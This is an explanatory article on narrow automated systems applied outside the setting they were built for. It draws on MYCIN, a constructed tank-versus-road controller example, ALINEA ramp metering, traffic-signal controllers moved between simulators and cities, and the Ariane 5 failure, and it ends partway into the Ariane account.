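# Narrow Automated Systems Used Outside the Setting They Were Built For

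## What it means to use a narrow system outside its design domain

A narrow system is a program that does one kind of task, such as timing a set of traffic lights, guiding a rocket or looking for tumours in scans. It may use hand-written rules, control equations or a trained model. Narrow systems run a large part of industry and transport, and many do their one task better than a person would. Engineers design and test each system for particular inputs, machinery, operators and connections, and the full set of these conditions is its design domain. Misapplication means using a system in a setting, or for a task, outside that domain, whether or not anyone notices. Misapplication is most worrying in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport, where a program that no longer fits its surroundings can damage equipment, injure people or give access to unauthorised people or programs.

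### Terms from law and engineering

Makers seldom write down a design domain in full, although developers of automated cars come close with an "operational design domain" that lists roads, speeds and weather. Makers do publish an intended purpose. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's website, defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The intended purpose can differ from the design domain, because a brochure that promises a wider use enlarges the intended purpose, at least on paper, without changing what the engineers tested. Legislators evidently expected some misuse, since the same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human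 behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

Engineers use the term operational technology for computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as examples. A common component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery according to a stored program. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 EU directive. The EU's railway agency reproduces the wording under the heading *Critical infrastructure*, defining it as an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or a part of one, that is necessary for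 providing an essential service. The two categories only partly overlap. The heating controller in an office block is operational technology but hardly critical infrastructure, while a bank's payment records may be critical without moving any machinery.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the clearest early account of a program at the edge of its domain. It uses MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, to show what such programs lacked. An expert system applies a human specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to one field. MYCIN's field was bacterial infection of the blood and, later, meningitis. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs needed common sense.

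Each MYCIN rule had a pattern and an action. The program compared the pattern with the facts it held about the case. If they matched, it filled in the pattern's variables with the matching values and carried out the action; if not, it tried another rule. Under one rule, if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 was a measure of certainty, not a probability. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the program reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and asked the physician for facts as the rules required them. The physician typed single words or stock phrases, so the program never had to interpret free English. At the end it printed a recommended course of antibiotics.

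McCarthy then listed what the program could hold information about, which he called its ontology: bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It did not include doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were only partly included, since MYCIN collected facts about the current case but could not compare one patient with another. Its makers report that the diagnostic part had the names of 120 organisms and explicit rules linking 25 of them to evidence.

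MYCIN performed well inside its domain. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer had written any. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable pathogen. Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, and the program worked from written summaries, not at a bedside. Its makers planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran one, and they retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

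The cholera example shows the same program used slightly outside its design domain. McCarthy wrote that if MYCIN is told a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and the diarrhoea needs immediate treatment. MYCIN could represent the bacterium, the site and the antibiotic, so its rules produced a recommendation without malfunctioning. They could not take the risk of death into account because the program had no variable for it.

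McCarthy also mentioned that when a user typed the name of a bacterium that was new to the program, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". An unrecognized word stopped the consultation, but MYCIN had no check for whether a case was within its competence. If a user described a case beyond its competence in words it recognized, it produced advice in the same form as good advice.

McCarthy called this condition brittleness. By his definition, brittle programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually do not detect their own limitations. The difficulty of extending them mainly makes work for people who want to enlarge the program. Misapplication is dangerous because the program does not detect its limitations, so users get no warning when they leave the design domain.

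McCarthy qualified his own example by noting that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors. Some would have allowed it if someone kept its medical knowledge current, while others thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the stricter view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots, but he accepted that a program might need some common sense even in so narrow a field.

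The reply is a good one. It shifts the question from the program alone to the program and its user, and a competent user can make a brittle program safe. But that user must have the knowledge the program lacks and a chance to apply it before the output is acted on. A doctor reading a printout has both. The reply fails if a nurse with no training in infectious disease reads the same printout, or if the output goes directly to an infusion pump.

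### The argument in steps

Put generally, the case against moving narrow systems without care runs like this:

1. A narrow system works correctly only under assumptions about its inputs, the thing it controls, its users, and who or what can reach it.
2. A new setting breaks some of these assumptions.
3. The system gives no sign of the break, and people trust it because of its record in the old setting.
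4. Because the system can act on equipment, or has a connection to other systems, the broken assumption leads to physical harm or to access that nobody intended.

The assumptions about inputs concern their range, their format and the vocabulary that describes them. MYCIN's makers were unusually explicit here. Their method, they wrote, suits problems with a predefined list of possible answers and a bounded vocabulary, in which the program explains one snapshot of data, once. Continuous monitoring, where hypotheses need frequent revision as readings arrive, falls outside. An intensive care unit could thus break MYCIN's assumptions while supplying nothing but valid readings. Trained models have the same weakness in another form. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to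 conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and gives the case of language software that handles a speaker from New York City and fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. (How far the much broader models of recent years escape this is a separate question.)

Assumptions about what a program controls are easier to overlook because they are often built into its equations and constants. A water tank controller, for example, relies on an estimate of how quickly the tank fills. On a smaller tank, it may close the valve too late even though every sensor reading stays within the expected range. MYCIN didn't control anything, but its advice still rested on the assumption that the patient would live long enough to finish the course of antibiotics.

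A single line of a program's instructions may show what kind of user it was designed for. MYCIN's opening text, in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, includes the assumption that "you have a patient who may have an infection". This line is meant for someone like McCarthy's sensible physician, who has examined the patient, has judged infection plausible, and can read a laboratory report.

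Unlike the others, the assumption about who can reach the system can fail while every output remains correct. Stouffer and colleagues describe early operational technology as isolated, with proprietary protocols and specialised hardware. An engineer working on such equipment could reasonably assume that anyone able to send it a command was already on the premises. Owners later adopted standard computers, operating systems and network protocols to link plant to office systems and allow remote access, and much of the isolation disappeared. Wireless links also made the equipment reachable by people nearby who have no physical access to it. The control logic may be unchanged and still right for the pump it runs, but different people can now send it commands.

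The claim that the system gives no sign has exceptions, such as MYCIN's "unrecognized response". A warning appears only if somebody wrote a check for the assumption that fails, and programmers cannot write a check on a quantity that the program does not represent. Cummings's example of misplaced trust is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that regulators grounded after two fatal crashes. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, and in her account this led to a careless assumption that the new control software did not need to be treated as a new component. She places that software at about level 5 or 6 on the nine-level scale of technological readiness that originated at NASA, and the aircraft itself at level 9. The example shows how an older system's good record can lead people to trust a new component, but it supports only part of the argument, since Boeing put new software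 into an old aircraft and did not move old software into a new setting.

MYCIN provides no evidence about the last step, because it printed advice for a person to read and never entered clinical use. The evidence has to come from operational technology, where, according to Stouffer and colleagues, program logic directly affects the physical world, with risks to life, the environment and production.

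A narrow system does not necessarily fail when it is moved to a new setting. MYCIN's makers developed it for infections of the blood, then extended it to meningitis by adding the necessary medical knowledge, and they tested the result before drawing conclusions about it. They also removed the medical content and used the remaining framework, EMYCIN, to build expert systems in other areas of medicine and in engineering. In both cases, people worked out which parts depended on the old setting and replaced them. The argument applies to moves in which nobody does that work. It does not establish how often those moves fail, and the rate would be hard to find because people have little reason to report a system that works well in a new setting.

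### Defects, gradual change and attack

Accounts of automation failures often group misapplication with other problems that need different remedies. One such problem is a defect that appears in the setting the system was built for. In the meningitis test, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for a *Listeria* infection, while most of the evaluators used a combination of two drugs. Meningitis was within MYCIN's domain, so if the evaluators were right, its rules needed correcting.

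Sometimes a system's setting stays the same while conditions within it change. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and new antibiotics soon made its drug knowledge out of date. The intended user was still a physician choosing treatment for an infected patient. The program needed maintenance, which the more favourable of McCarthy's experts had set as a condition.

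A deliberate attack needs someone who wants the system to fail. Cummings describes an experiment in which researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, causing a vision algorithm to read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Such algorithms are meant to read road signs, but the researchers had altered this one to defeat the algorithm.

These categories are not always easy to separate. Enough gradual change amounts to a new setting, but there is no agreed threshold. Misapplication and attack can also occur in sequence. A utility that connects a controller to the internet when its designers had assumed an isolated cabinet has misapplied it, even though the controller has not moved. If an intruder later uses the connection to stop a pump, that is an attack, and the intruder is rightly blamed, but blaming the intruder does not remove the connection.

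### The argument in the AI literature

The closest published argument to this one comes from research on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for designers who treat a program apart from the society around it. One, the portability trap, is failing to understand how an algorithm designed for one social context may mislead, be inaccurate or otherwise do harm in another. The paper traces this trap to the training of programmers, who learn to regard reusable code as more useful and elegant. Machine learning strengthens the habit by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will make a bad employee are all binary classification, so one algorithm appears to suit all three.

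Selbst and colleagues add that the trap can occur within a single field, for instance when a tool passes from one court's jurisdiction to another. They also explain why standard technical remedies such as domain adaptation fall short. These methods treat a change of context as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, from *P*(*x*, *y*) to *Q*(*x*, *y*), and adjust the model to fit the new distribution. But a court where judges routinely ignore the score, or use it to set sentences instead of bail, may have the same *P* as before, because the distribution doesn't include what people do with the output.

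Selbst and colleagues come closest to discussing infrastructure in a case they take from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied generators and light bulbs that French engineers had developed for a project in West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had worked to different electrical standards and had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Selbst and colleagues conclude that moving a technology to a different context will always disrupt the outcomes its designer intended. One case can't support a claim that strong, and MYCIN's successful extension to meningitis counts against it.

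Selbst and colleagues use the portability trap to describe how assumptions stop holding when a system moves between social settings, and to explain why skilled people overlook this. They are concerned with unfairness and do not discuss controllers that act on machinery, or access to such controllers. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) come closer to that subject in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, which examines how other branches of AI research respond to the same traps. One branch studies autonomous systems that work around people, including traffic signal networks, and they identify accidents as its characteristic risk. However, their aim is to reform the training of graduate students, and they use traffic signals to illustrate how far autonomy has spread.

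Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight pathways, according to whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was deliberate, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own self-modification. Traffic lights and nuclear power plants appear in a passage reprinted from one of his earlier papers, which describes such systems as "only one serious design flaw away" from disaster for millions of people. The passage goes on to discuss malicious software, and he files it under deliberate harm before deployment, in keeping with his main thesis that AI made malevolent on purpose is the gravest danger. The passage supports the claim that faults in infrastructure software can have very large consequences, but it doesn't address sound programs used in the wrong setting.

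His category for environmental causes after deployment covers stray hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. He directly mentions use outside the design domain only under mistakes after deployment, in half a sentence noting that a system "may also exhibit incompetence in other domains". He attributes this to a general misalignment of values. McCarthy's explanation is more modest and fits MYCIN better, because a program with no variable for death can overlook death without having the wrong values.

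The argument that a change of setting can lead to unintended access draws on control-system security, not on Selbst and colleagues or Yampolskiy. Stouffer and colleagues warn owners about unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, and about false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action.

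## Industrial control methods applied to road traffic

Using an industrial process controller to manage road traffic would clearly be a misapplication. An engineer who knew tanks might expect a road to behave like one, since something flows into each, stays a while and flows out. No accident of exactly this kind appears to be on record, so the worked example below is hypothetical, with invented numbers.

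The nearest records concern equipment used in its intended setting. RISI's *Online Incident Database*, a list of control system failures last updated in January 2015, includes the 2008 shutdown of the Dublin Port Tunnel after its SCADA system failed. SCADA software lets operators monitor and control equipment remotely, and this system was being used to run a tunnel, as intended. In NANOG's *Traffic Light Control*, a 2011 thread on a mailing list for network engineers, a contributor describes a junction with a non-standard configuration that ran on normally sensible default settings. The technician heard horns, saw a couple of near misses, switched the signals back to flashing and called for help before anyone collided. The default settings were misapplied on a small scale, but the account is an anecdote, and the equipment was made for traffic.

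In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined a general AI system running the roads of an Australian state around 2050. They mapped its tasks and the people and machines it would deal with, considered what would happen if each exchange of information failed, and identified 363 risks. Their system is built for roads, so the forecast does not cover a controller brought in from another industry.

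### A constructed example: the tank and the road

A water tank with an outlet at the bottom drains faster when the water is deeper, because the pressure at the outlet is higher. If water enters at a steady rate within the outlet's capacity, the level settles where outflow equals inflow. A controller can rely on this happening whether the tank starts nearly empty or nearly full.

Now take a one-kilometre stretch of road. Its density *k* is the number of vehicles on each kilometre, and its flow *q* is the number that pass per hour. In the simplest model, speed falls in a straight line from *v* on an empty road to zero at the jam density *kj*, which gives

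*q* = *v*·*k*(1 − *k*/*kj*).

With *v* = 100 km/h and *kj* = 120 vehicles/km, flow peaks at 3,000 vehicles/h when *k* = 60. Beyond that density, each additional vehicle slows the others so much that fewer get through.

Suppose 2,500 vehicles enter every hour, well below the peak. Density on the stretch changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow, so it stays constant only where *q* = 2,500, which happens at about *k* = 35 and *k* = 84. At both *k* = 30 and *k* = 90, vehicles leave at 2,250 per hour, so the stretch gains vehicles. If the road starts at *k* = 30, the outflow rises as vehicles accumulate, and density settles near 35. If it starts at *k* = 90, each extra vehicle reduces the outflow, so the stretch fills faster and faster and, with these numbers, jams solid in about two minutes.

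A cautious controller designed for tank behaviour would compare the inflow of 2,500 with the maximum outflow of 3,000 and take no action. That would be correct for a tank at any level, but for this road only at densities below about 84 vehicles/km.

A more active controller would make the jam worse. Suppose it must hold the outflow at 2,500 and its sensor reads 2,250. In a tank, the remedy is to let more in, because a higher level pushes more out. This also works on the road at *k* = 30. At *k* = 90, admitting more vehicles reduces the outflow, and the controller responds by admitting still more. The slope of the flow curve, *v*(1 − 2*k*/*kj*), is +50 at the lower density and −50 at the higher one, so the same correction has an equal and opposite effect.

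This mismatch is worse than the one caused by moving a controller to a smaller tank, which an engineer could correct by changing a constant. No constant would work on the road, because the direction of the effect changes with density and a flow reading of 2,250 is the same on both sides of the peak. The sensor works and the reading is in range, but the controller has no variable for which side of the peak the road is on. Cutting the crowded road's inflow to 2,000 for just over a minute would bring the density below the upper balance point, after which the road could take 2,500 again and would clear by itself.

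The model leaves out a good deal. On a real motorway, vehicles that do not fit wait upstream, so a queue grows backwards instead of a single kilometre filling completely as traffic keeps entering. But flow on real roads does fall above a certain density, and traffic engineers have designed controllers around that density.

### ALINEA, a control rule rebuilt for traffic

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway slip road that lets vehicles join a few at a time. The best-known rule for setting one is ALINEA, whose French name means linear feedback control of a motorway entrance. *The State-of-the-Art of Coordinated Ramp Control with Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2019) dates it to a 1991 paper by Markos Papageorgiou and colleagues. The rule is

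*r*(*t*) = *r*(*t* − 1) + *K*[*ô* − *o*(*t*)].

Here *r* is the number of vehicles per hour the meter admits, and *o* is the occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector in the road. The target occupancy is *ô*, and the gain *K* sets how strongly the meter reacts. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), which describes a collection of traffic controllers for simulation, places the detector 40 to 100 metres downstream of where the ramp joins.

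*Coordinated Ramp Metering Control based on Scalable Nonlinear Traffic Dynamics Model Discovery* (2025) uses a gain of 70 vehicles/h for each percentage point and a target of 15%. If the detector reads 18%, the rule lowers the ramp flow by 210 vehicles/h at the next step, and if it reads 12%, the rule raises the flow by the same amount. Each green lasts two seconds and lets one vehicle through, so the meter changes the flow by changing the length of the red. The red lasts two seconds at 900 vehicles/h and a little over three at 690. The flow can range from 200 to 1,800 vehicles/h.

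The rule uses integral feedback, a standard method in industrial control. Each correction adds to the previous rate, so the rule keeps adjusting until occupancy reaches the target. Its designers changed everything that depended on the road. They measured occupancy, which keeps rising as the road fills, whereas flow rises and then falls. They also set the target at the occupancy where flow is greatest. In the constructed example that point is *k* = 60, so a rule of this type would correctly admit more traffic at 30 and less at 90. MYCIN's developers had done comparable work for meningitis.

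ALINEA requires little information about a particular road, so it is easy to move from one ramp to another. *An Integrated and Scalable Platform for Proactive Event-Driven Traffic Management* (2017) notes that the only road parameter in the rule is the critical density, the density at which flow peaks, and estimates it from live data. An error in that value makes ALINEA less effective. *Sufficient Optimality Conditions for Distributed, Non-Predictive Ramp Metering* (2016) simulated the Rocade Sud, a French urban motorway, with the traffic of 14 April 2014, and compared ALINEA with an ideal controller given the road's exact flow curve. ALINEA did slightly worse, which the paper attributes to imperfect knowledge of the curve.

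Engineers tried the rule on real traffic early. The bibliography of *Ramp metering* (2021) lists a "real life study" that Haj-Salem, Blosseville and Papageorgiou presented in London in 1990, a year before the paper usually cited as ALINEA's origin. ALINEA has since become one of the most widely implemented ramp metering methods, according to *sumoITScontrol*. Thirty years of use on motorways is good evidence that the transfer from control theory worked, although it does not show how much the rule reduces delay at a given ramp.

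ALINEA responds only to traffic near one ramp, but a jam further along may require holding vehicles back where the road is still clear. It also cannot cut the ramp flow below the minimum that operators set so that drivers do not wait indefinitely. Researchers have produced many variants to address these limits. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), for example, adds a term for the flows at neighbouring ramps, partly to share the waiting more fairly among drivers at different entrances.

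### Learned controllers moved between simulators

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control traffic signals by trying out choices in a simulator and receiving a reward when queues are short. It gradually forms a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next phase from the current traffic. A phase is a set of movements that can have green together without crossing. The simulator's vehicles, roads and traffic are therefore the controller's design domain, although nobody writes these assumptions down as an equation.

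*Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of how a traffic signal controller performs outside the setting it was trained in. The researchers trained the controller in a simulator called CityFlow and tested it in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Throughout the paper, "real-world" performance means performance in SUMO, with simulated vehicles. Using a simulator makes the experiment repeatable and avoids affecting actual drivers.

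The researchers then altered the vehicles in SUMO, which by default accelerate at 2.6 m/s² and start the moment the light changes. For snow, they reduced acceleration to 0.5 m/s², weakened the brakes and added a half-second delay at the start. They also modelled rain, and roads used by lightly and heavily loaded lorries. Under the same policy, the average journey took 111 seconds in CityFlow, while in SUMO it ranged from 159 seconds with lightly loaded lorries to 332 seconds in snow.

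Their remedy adapts a method from robotics, grounded action transformation, which makes the training simulator behave more like the target:

1. A forward model, trained on data from the target, takes the traffic state *s* and the policy's chosen action *a* and predicts the state that would follow in the target.
2. An inverse model, trained in the simulator, finds the action *â* that would produce this predicted state in the simulator.
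3. The simulator carries out *â* in place of *a*, and the policy learns from the result.

The substituted action is *â* = *h*(*s*, *f*(*s*, *a*)), where *f* is the forward model and *h* the inverse model. The policy therefore trains on something like snowbound traffic without leaving the simulator. Da and colleagues added a rule that the simulator carries out the original action, *a*, if the models are too uncertain about *â*.

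In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several junctions, each with its own controller. With several junctions, a substitute action at one is correct only if the neighbouring junctions keep to their planned actions, but they may be substituting too. The researchers gave each junction's models information about its neighbours, and either had junctions take turns making substitutions or let each one do so at random, with a low probability. The table gives average journey times in seconds, and the figures for the later paper are from the random version.

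| Test | Training simulator | Moved unchanged | After adaptation | Share of increase recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da and colleagues, light lorries | 111 | 159 | 145 | 30% |
| Same, heavy lorries | 111 | 177 | 165 | 19% |
| Same, rain | 111 | 206 | 183 | 24% |
| Same, snow | 111 | 332 | 284 | 22% |
| Turnau and colleagues, 3 junctions, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 | 25% |
| Same, 3 junctions, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 | 5% |
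| Same, 16 junctions, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 | 12% |
| Same, 16 junctions, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 | 10% |

The increases overstate the harm done by using a controller outside its original setting. Vehicles that pull away at a fifth of the normal rate will take longer to cross a junction whatever the signals do, and the change of simulator may also add some delay. A fairer comparison would be with a controller trained in the snow from the start. The time recovered by adaptation is more informative, because the weather and vehicles are the same before and after. At least that much of the delay came from the policy. This figure slightly overstates the later method's benefit, because Turnau and colleagues reported the training round from each trial that had the best result in the target setting.

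Adaptation can also make performance worse. When Da and colleagues fixed the uncertainty threshold at a poor value instead of letting it follow the models' recent uncertainty, the increase in journey time with light lorries was 69 seconds, compared with 48 seconds without adaptation. In the 16-junction network of Turnau and colleagues, a version with one central model for all junctions performed no better than the unadapted policies.

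*Prompt to Transfer* (2023) tried to supply the missing knowledge from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The method gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a description such as a snowy day on a normal road with seven vehicles, and asked for likely acceleration, braking and starting delay. The answers followed the same trend as the true settings. With these estimates, journeys in snow took 310 seconds, down from 332 but still longer than the 284 that Da and colleagues had reached in the same test by checking for uncertainty.

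### New traffic and new cities

A signal controller can face unfamiliar conditions when weather changes how vehicles move, or when the number of vehicles or their destinations change. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, tested changes in number and destination at one hypothetical four-way junction. They compared learned controllers with actuated control, the common method in which detectors extend or end a green light according to fixed rules. They retuned the actuated control for every traffic pattern but left the learned controllers unchanged.

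When trained and tested on the same traffic pattern, the learned controller cut average delay by between 11% and 30%, depending on the movement. It still did well on a fairly similar pattern. On a very different one, with a dissimilarity score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, eastbound vehicles going straight on or turning left waited longer than under actuated control. A second controller, trained on three patterns, outperformed actuated control on most movements in that very different pattern, but it learned more slowly. It did slightly worse on two left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to its being designed to reduce total delay.

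The paper fairly describes the second controller as more robust, but one of its two additional training patterns was also much closer to the difficult test, with a dissimilarity of 0.35. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a design domain closer to the test rather than from a general ability to handle unusual traffic. Either way, the advice for a city engineer is to train the controller on the patterns likely to occur at the junction.

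A controller moved to another road network also has to handle a different layout. *LATS* (2026) trained controllers on a regular grid of 25 junctions and tested them on a model of Monaco's irregular streets. Every method tested performed worse on the Monaco model, including the paper's own, which remained the best overall.

For a broader comparison in *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a range of learned controllers on one artificial network of 16 junctions and ran them unchanged on five sets of traffic data from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. Several did worse than fixed timing, which does not respond to traffic. On the first Jinan set, vehicles took an average of 453 seconds under fixed timing, 472 under a learned controller called CoLight and 663 under a later version of it. Such controllers beat the traditional methods when trained directly on each test set,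 so the poor results came from using them outside the network they were trained on.

MaxPressure, a much simpler method, still worked after the same move. It is a hand-written rule that gives green according to the queues in each direction, and its result on the first Jinan set was 274 seconds with no training. Like ALINEA, it works from a current measurement and contains little information about any one place. Training had fitted the learned controllers to details of the artificial network that were of no use in Jinan.

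*SelectLight* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines an optimiser with a learned policy. The optimiser draws up several signal plans from the current traffic, and the policy only picks one of them. When the system moves to another network, the optimiser makes new plans for the new roads. In simulations of two networks with 28 junctions each, the system's performance fell less after a move than that of controllers that had learned to set the signals directly.

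In all these experiments, the harm from a bad match is delay. The controllers choose among phases that keep crossing streams apart, and Kwesiga and colleagues also block any choice that would break the minimum green or clearance times. As long as the list of phases is right for the junction, a misplaced controller can keep drivers waiting but cannot give two crossing streams a green light at the same time. The near misses in the NANOG story happened at a junction where the settings themselves did not fit.

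### Controllers built on language models

Language models might be expected to transfer better to new settings, because they draw on information about traffic from outside any one simulator. The evidence so far supports this, with some qualifications. Traffic-R1 is a small language model with three billion parameters that reads a written description of the queues at a junction, reasons in text and chooses a signal phase. Zou and colleagues trained it first on 3,000 decisions that human traffic experts had approved or corrected, and then in the artificial network.

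Traffic-R1 had the shortest journey times of all the methods when it was applied without changes to the five Jinan and Hangzhou sets. On the first Jinan set, for example, its time was 270 seconds, compared with 272 for Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters and no special training in traffic. These are large improvements on the older learned controllers. The advantage over MaxPressure was only 1% to 7%, which is small for a method that needs a language model at every junction.

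A language model's general knowledge may not be enough to control traffic. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) found that a Llama model with eight billion parameters and no training for the task failed to complete it on the busier Hangzhou dataset, even when given traffic forecasts. After training, the paper's language-model controllers transferred between cities better than two older learned controllers, but training in the target city still generally gave better results than training elsewhere.

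*OracleTSC* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on one junction and ran it on another without further training, where average travel time fell from 595 to 518 seconds. Transfer in the opposite direction also helped. *ProcessLight* (2026) again trains on one artificial dataset and tests on the five from Jinan and Hangzhou. Results from single junctions are weak support for general claims, though, and the five city datasets have become a standard test that designers know in advance.

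These tests are also narrower than the word "city" suggests. The Jinan and Hangzhou datasets supply a road layout and a record of arriving vehicles, and CityFlow simulates the traffic. Traffic-R1 was also trained in CityFlow, so the vehicles accelerate, brake and start as they did in training. The tests therefore leave out the differences in vehicle movement that Da and colleagues found greatly reduced performance. A language model might cope well with snow on the road, but success on these datasets is not evidence that it would.

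Zou and colleagues tested unusual events, such as accidents and people running onto the road, using 200 written examples based on traffic authorities' incident records. For events at a single junction, Traffic-R1 chose the same action as traffic managers in 85% of cases, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model. MaxPressure could not attempt the task, because a rule about queues cannot represent an accident. Traffic-R1 is therefore less brittle than the systems McCarthy described, but it still departed from the managers' choice about one time in seven, and it relies on a person or another program to describe the scene correctly in text.

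*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) argues against giving a language model direct control of signals because its answers may be inconsistent and may take too long to produce. The paper proposes that a conventional or learned controller choose the phases while the language model interprets forecasts, suggests adjustments and explains them to operators, with a safety filter on the resulting actions. This keeps the language model's wider knowledge without requiring an answer from it every few seconds, but it again raises the question of whether operators know enough to reject a bad suggestion.

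### Signals on real streets

The few reports from actual streets are encouraging. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run a busy junction known as The Hub since August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates what they will do next up to ten times a second, and selects the best timing from a set of allowable signal plans. Time spent in traffic at the junction fell by about 30%. Because the system bases its simulation on the road users it detects, it avoids much of the mismatch in the experiments above, but results from one junction don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

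Traffic-R1, a controller trained largely in simulation, has had a wider trial. It controls ten junctions, used by more than 55,000 drivers a day, in a Chinese city that Zou and colleagues do not name. Over six weeks they compared it with manual control by traffic staff. With Traffic-R1, the average queue was 9.3% shorter (31.3, down from 34.5) and the longest queue was 4.4% shorter. The staff time needed fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour.

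The trial did not include MaxPressure or well-tuned actuated control, so it cannot show that the language model was responsible for the gain. The published results cover queues and working hours but not collisions. Three of the seven researchers list an affiliation with PCITECH, a technology company. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the deployment, including safety and privacy rules, kept them from studying drivers' reactions or how often hallucination (producing false statements) makes the model unstable.

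## Ariane 5 and the Patriot battery: calculations that failed outside their limits

In the 1990s, two computers failed when people used them outside their limits. In February 1991, a US Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. In June 1996, the European Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight. Investigators traced each failure to a particular calculation and published enough detail for readers to repeat much of the arithmetic.

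### Ariane 5: a measuring unit from an older rocket

Ariane 5, Europe's successor to the Ariane 4 launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and delayed the programme by a year (Le Lann, 1996, *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The European and French space agencies appointed an independent inquiry, whose report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), is the main source for what follows.

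Ariane 5 navigated with an inertial reference unit, a box containing laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer. The unit calculated the rocket's angles and velocities from the turns and accelerations it measured, then sent them to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The unit needed a known starting orientation, so before launch an alignment program found the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. Because the program assumed that the rocket was standing still, its results were meaningless after liftoff.

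Ariane 4's designers let the alignment program run on into the flight so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in the last nine seconds, after the unit had switched to flight mode. Aligning the unit again from the beginning took 45 minutes or more, long enough to miss a short launch window. Continuing alignment for 50 seconds after the switch gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989.

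Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson calls that principle well founded, since people often introduce errors when they change software, particularly software they did not write. But she objects that running an unneeded function also carries a risk, and that nobody weighed the two risks against each other.

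### From overflow to break-up

The alignment program calculated the rocket's horizontal bias, which depended on its horizontal velocity. It then converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias never came near this limit while the program was running. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the horizontal bias exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

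The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board established what happened next:

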